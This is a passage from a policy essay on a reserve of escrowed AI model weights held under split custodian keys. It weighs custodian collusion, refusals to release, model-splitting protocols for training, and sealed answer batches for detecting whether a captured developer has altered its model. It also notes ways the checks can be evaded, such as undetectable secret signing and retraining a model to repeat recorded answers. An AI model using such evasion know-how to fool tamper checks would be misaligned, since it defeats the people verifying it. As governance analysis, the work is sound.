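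That argument applies only partly here, because custodians have less at stake than governments and may be easier to frighten. Publishing every application, answering questions without handing over the weights, and refusing to store models with especially dangerous abilities would all reduce the harm. Depositing models at launch creates another difficulty, because the reserve then contains the newest models as well as retired ones. The custodians could agree to use a model only for comparisons until its developer retires it, and to let applicants use it as a working assistant only after that, but three custodians could break this rule too.

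Custodians might also collude in secret. They can prove that they signed an approval by showing the signature, but it is much harder to prove that they didn't sign another one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that proving this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the signing key. Custodians who keep their shares on paper can't provide such evidence. Two of them could photograph their shares for a third, and the yearly checks would still find all five shares in place.

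Any three custodians can block a release, and they may do so to avoid lawsuits or because they don't believe the emergency is real. Their refusal would at least be visible. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of states with different interests would find it harder to withhold AI from everyone than a single state would. This seems likely to hold for custodians too, if their interests really differ, but five cautious institutions advised by similar lawyers could all refuse for the same reason. Requiring custodians to publish their reasons and giving applicants a quick appeal to an arbitrator would help, although an arbitrator can't make a custodian in another country hand over the paper that holds its share of the key.

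A third objection is that a captured developer still has its own copy. A reserve can't change that, but it can give everyone else a copy the captors haven't altered.

Researchers are looking for ways to train a model without any one party ever having all of it. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much retraining somebody with part of a model would need to restore its full performance, given the original training data or a simulator of the task. They used image classifiers and agents that played video games. The difficulty depended mainly on the type and location of the missing parameters, and less on their number. A developer that gave custodians 30% of a model might therefore be able to replace that part easily, while a smaller part from elsewhere in the model could be harder to replace.

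*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further with a protocol in which several participants train and run a model together, each holding only some of its layers. The protocol regularly changes the weights so that parts taken at different times don't fit together. In a much simplified version, one participant multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The protocol then picks a random factor, say 2, and changes the 6 to 12 and the 5 to 2.5, which keeps the product at 30. A thief who took the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would have a product of 15. The real method applies reversible transformations to whole layers.

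The paper reports that rebuilding the full model from parts taken at different times would cost about as much as training it from scratch. Participants who pooled parts from the same moment could presumably still assemble it. A developer using this method for a reserve would have to give up sole possession of its main product before training began, and a company seems unlikely to agree to that unless the law required it.

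The last objection is that an emergency may leave no time for a vote. In June, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the government's order. If custodians had approved an application that evening, the old model would have been running 16 to 20 days later. That estimate combines the 14-day delay with a recovery time of two to five and a half days, the range in ICANN's registry rehearsals. Anthropic switched its own models back on after 18 days.

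A shorter delay would make the reserve more useful in a fast crisis but leave less time to expose a false application. The custodians can partly avoid this trade-off by preparing for the most urgent question, whether somebody has changed the model. At the deposit, the auditor could record the model's answers to 10,000 questions, with random variation switched off, and seal them in ten batches, each under its own 2-of-5 key. Two custodians could then open a batch within hours and let investigators put the same 1,000 questions to the version in use, if they can still get access to it. Each batch would work for only one check, because a captured developer could afterwards train its model to repeat the old answers. A leaked batch would reveal only some questions and answers, so the custodians could open one on much weaker evidence than they would need for the weights.
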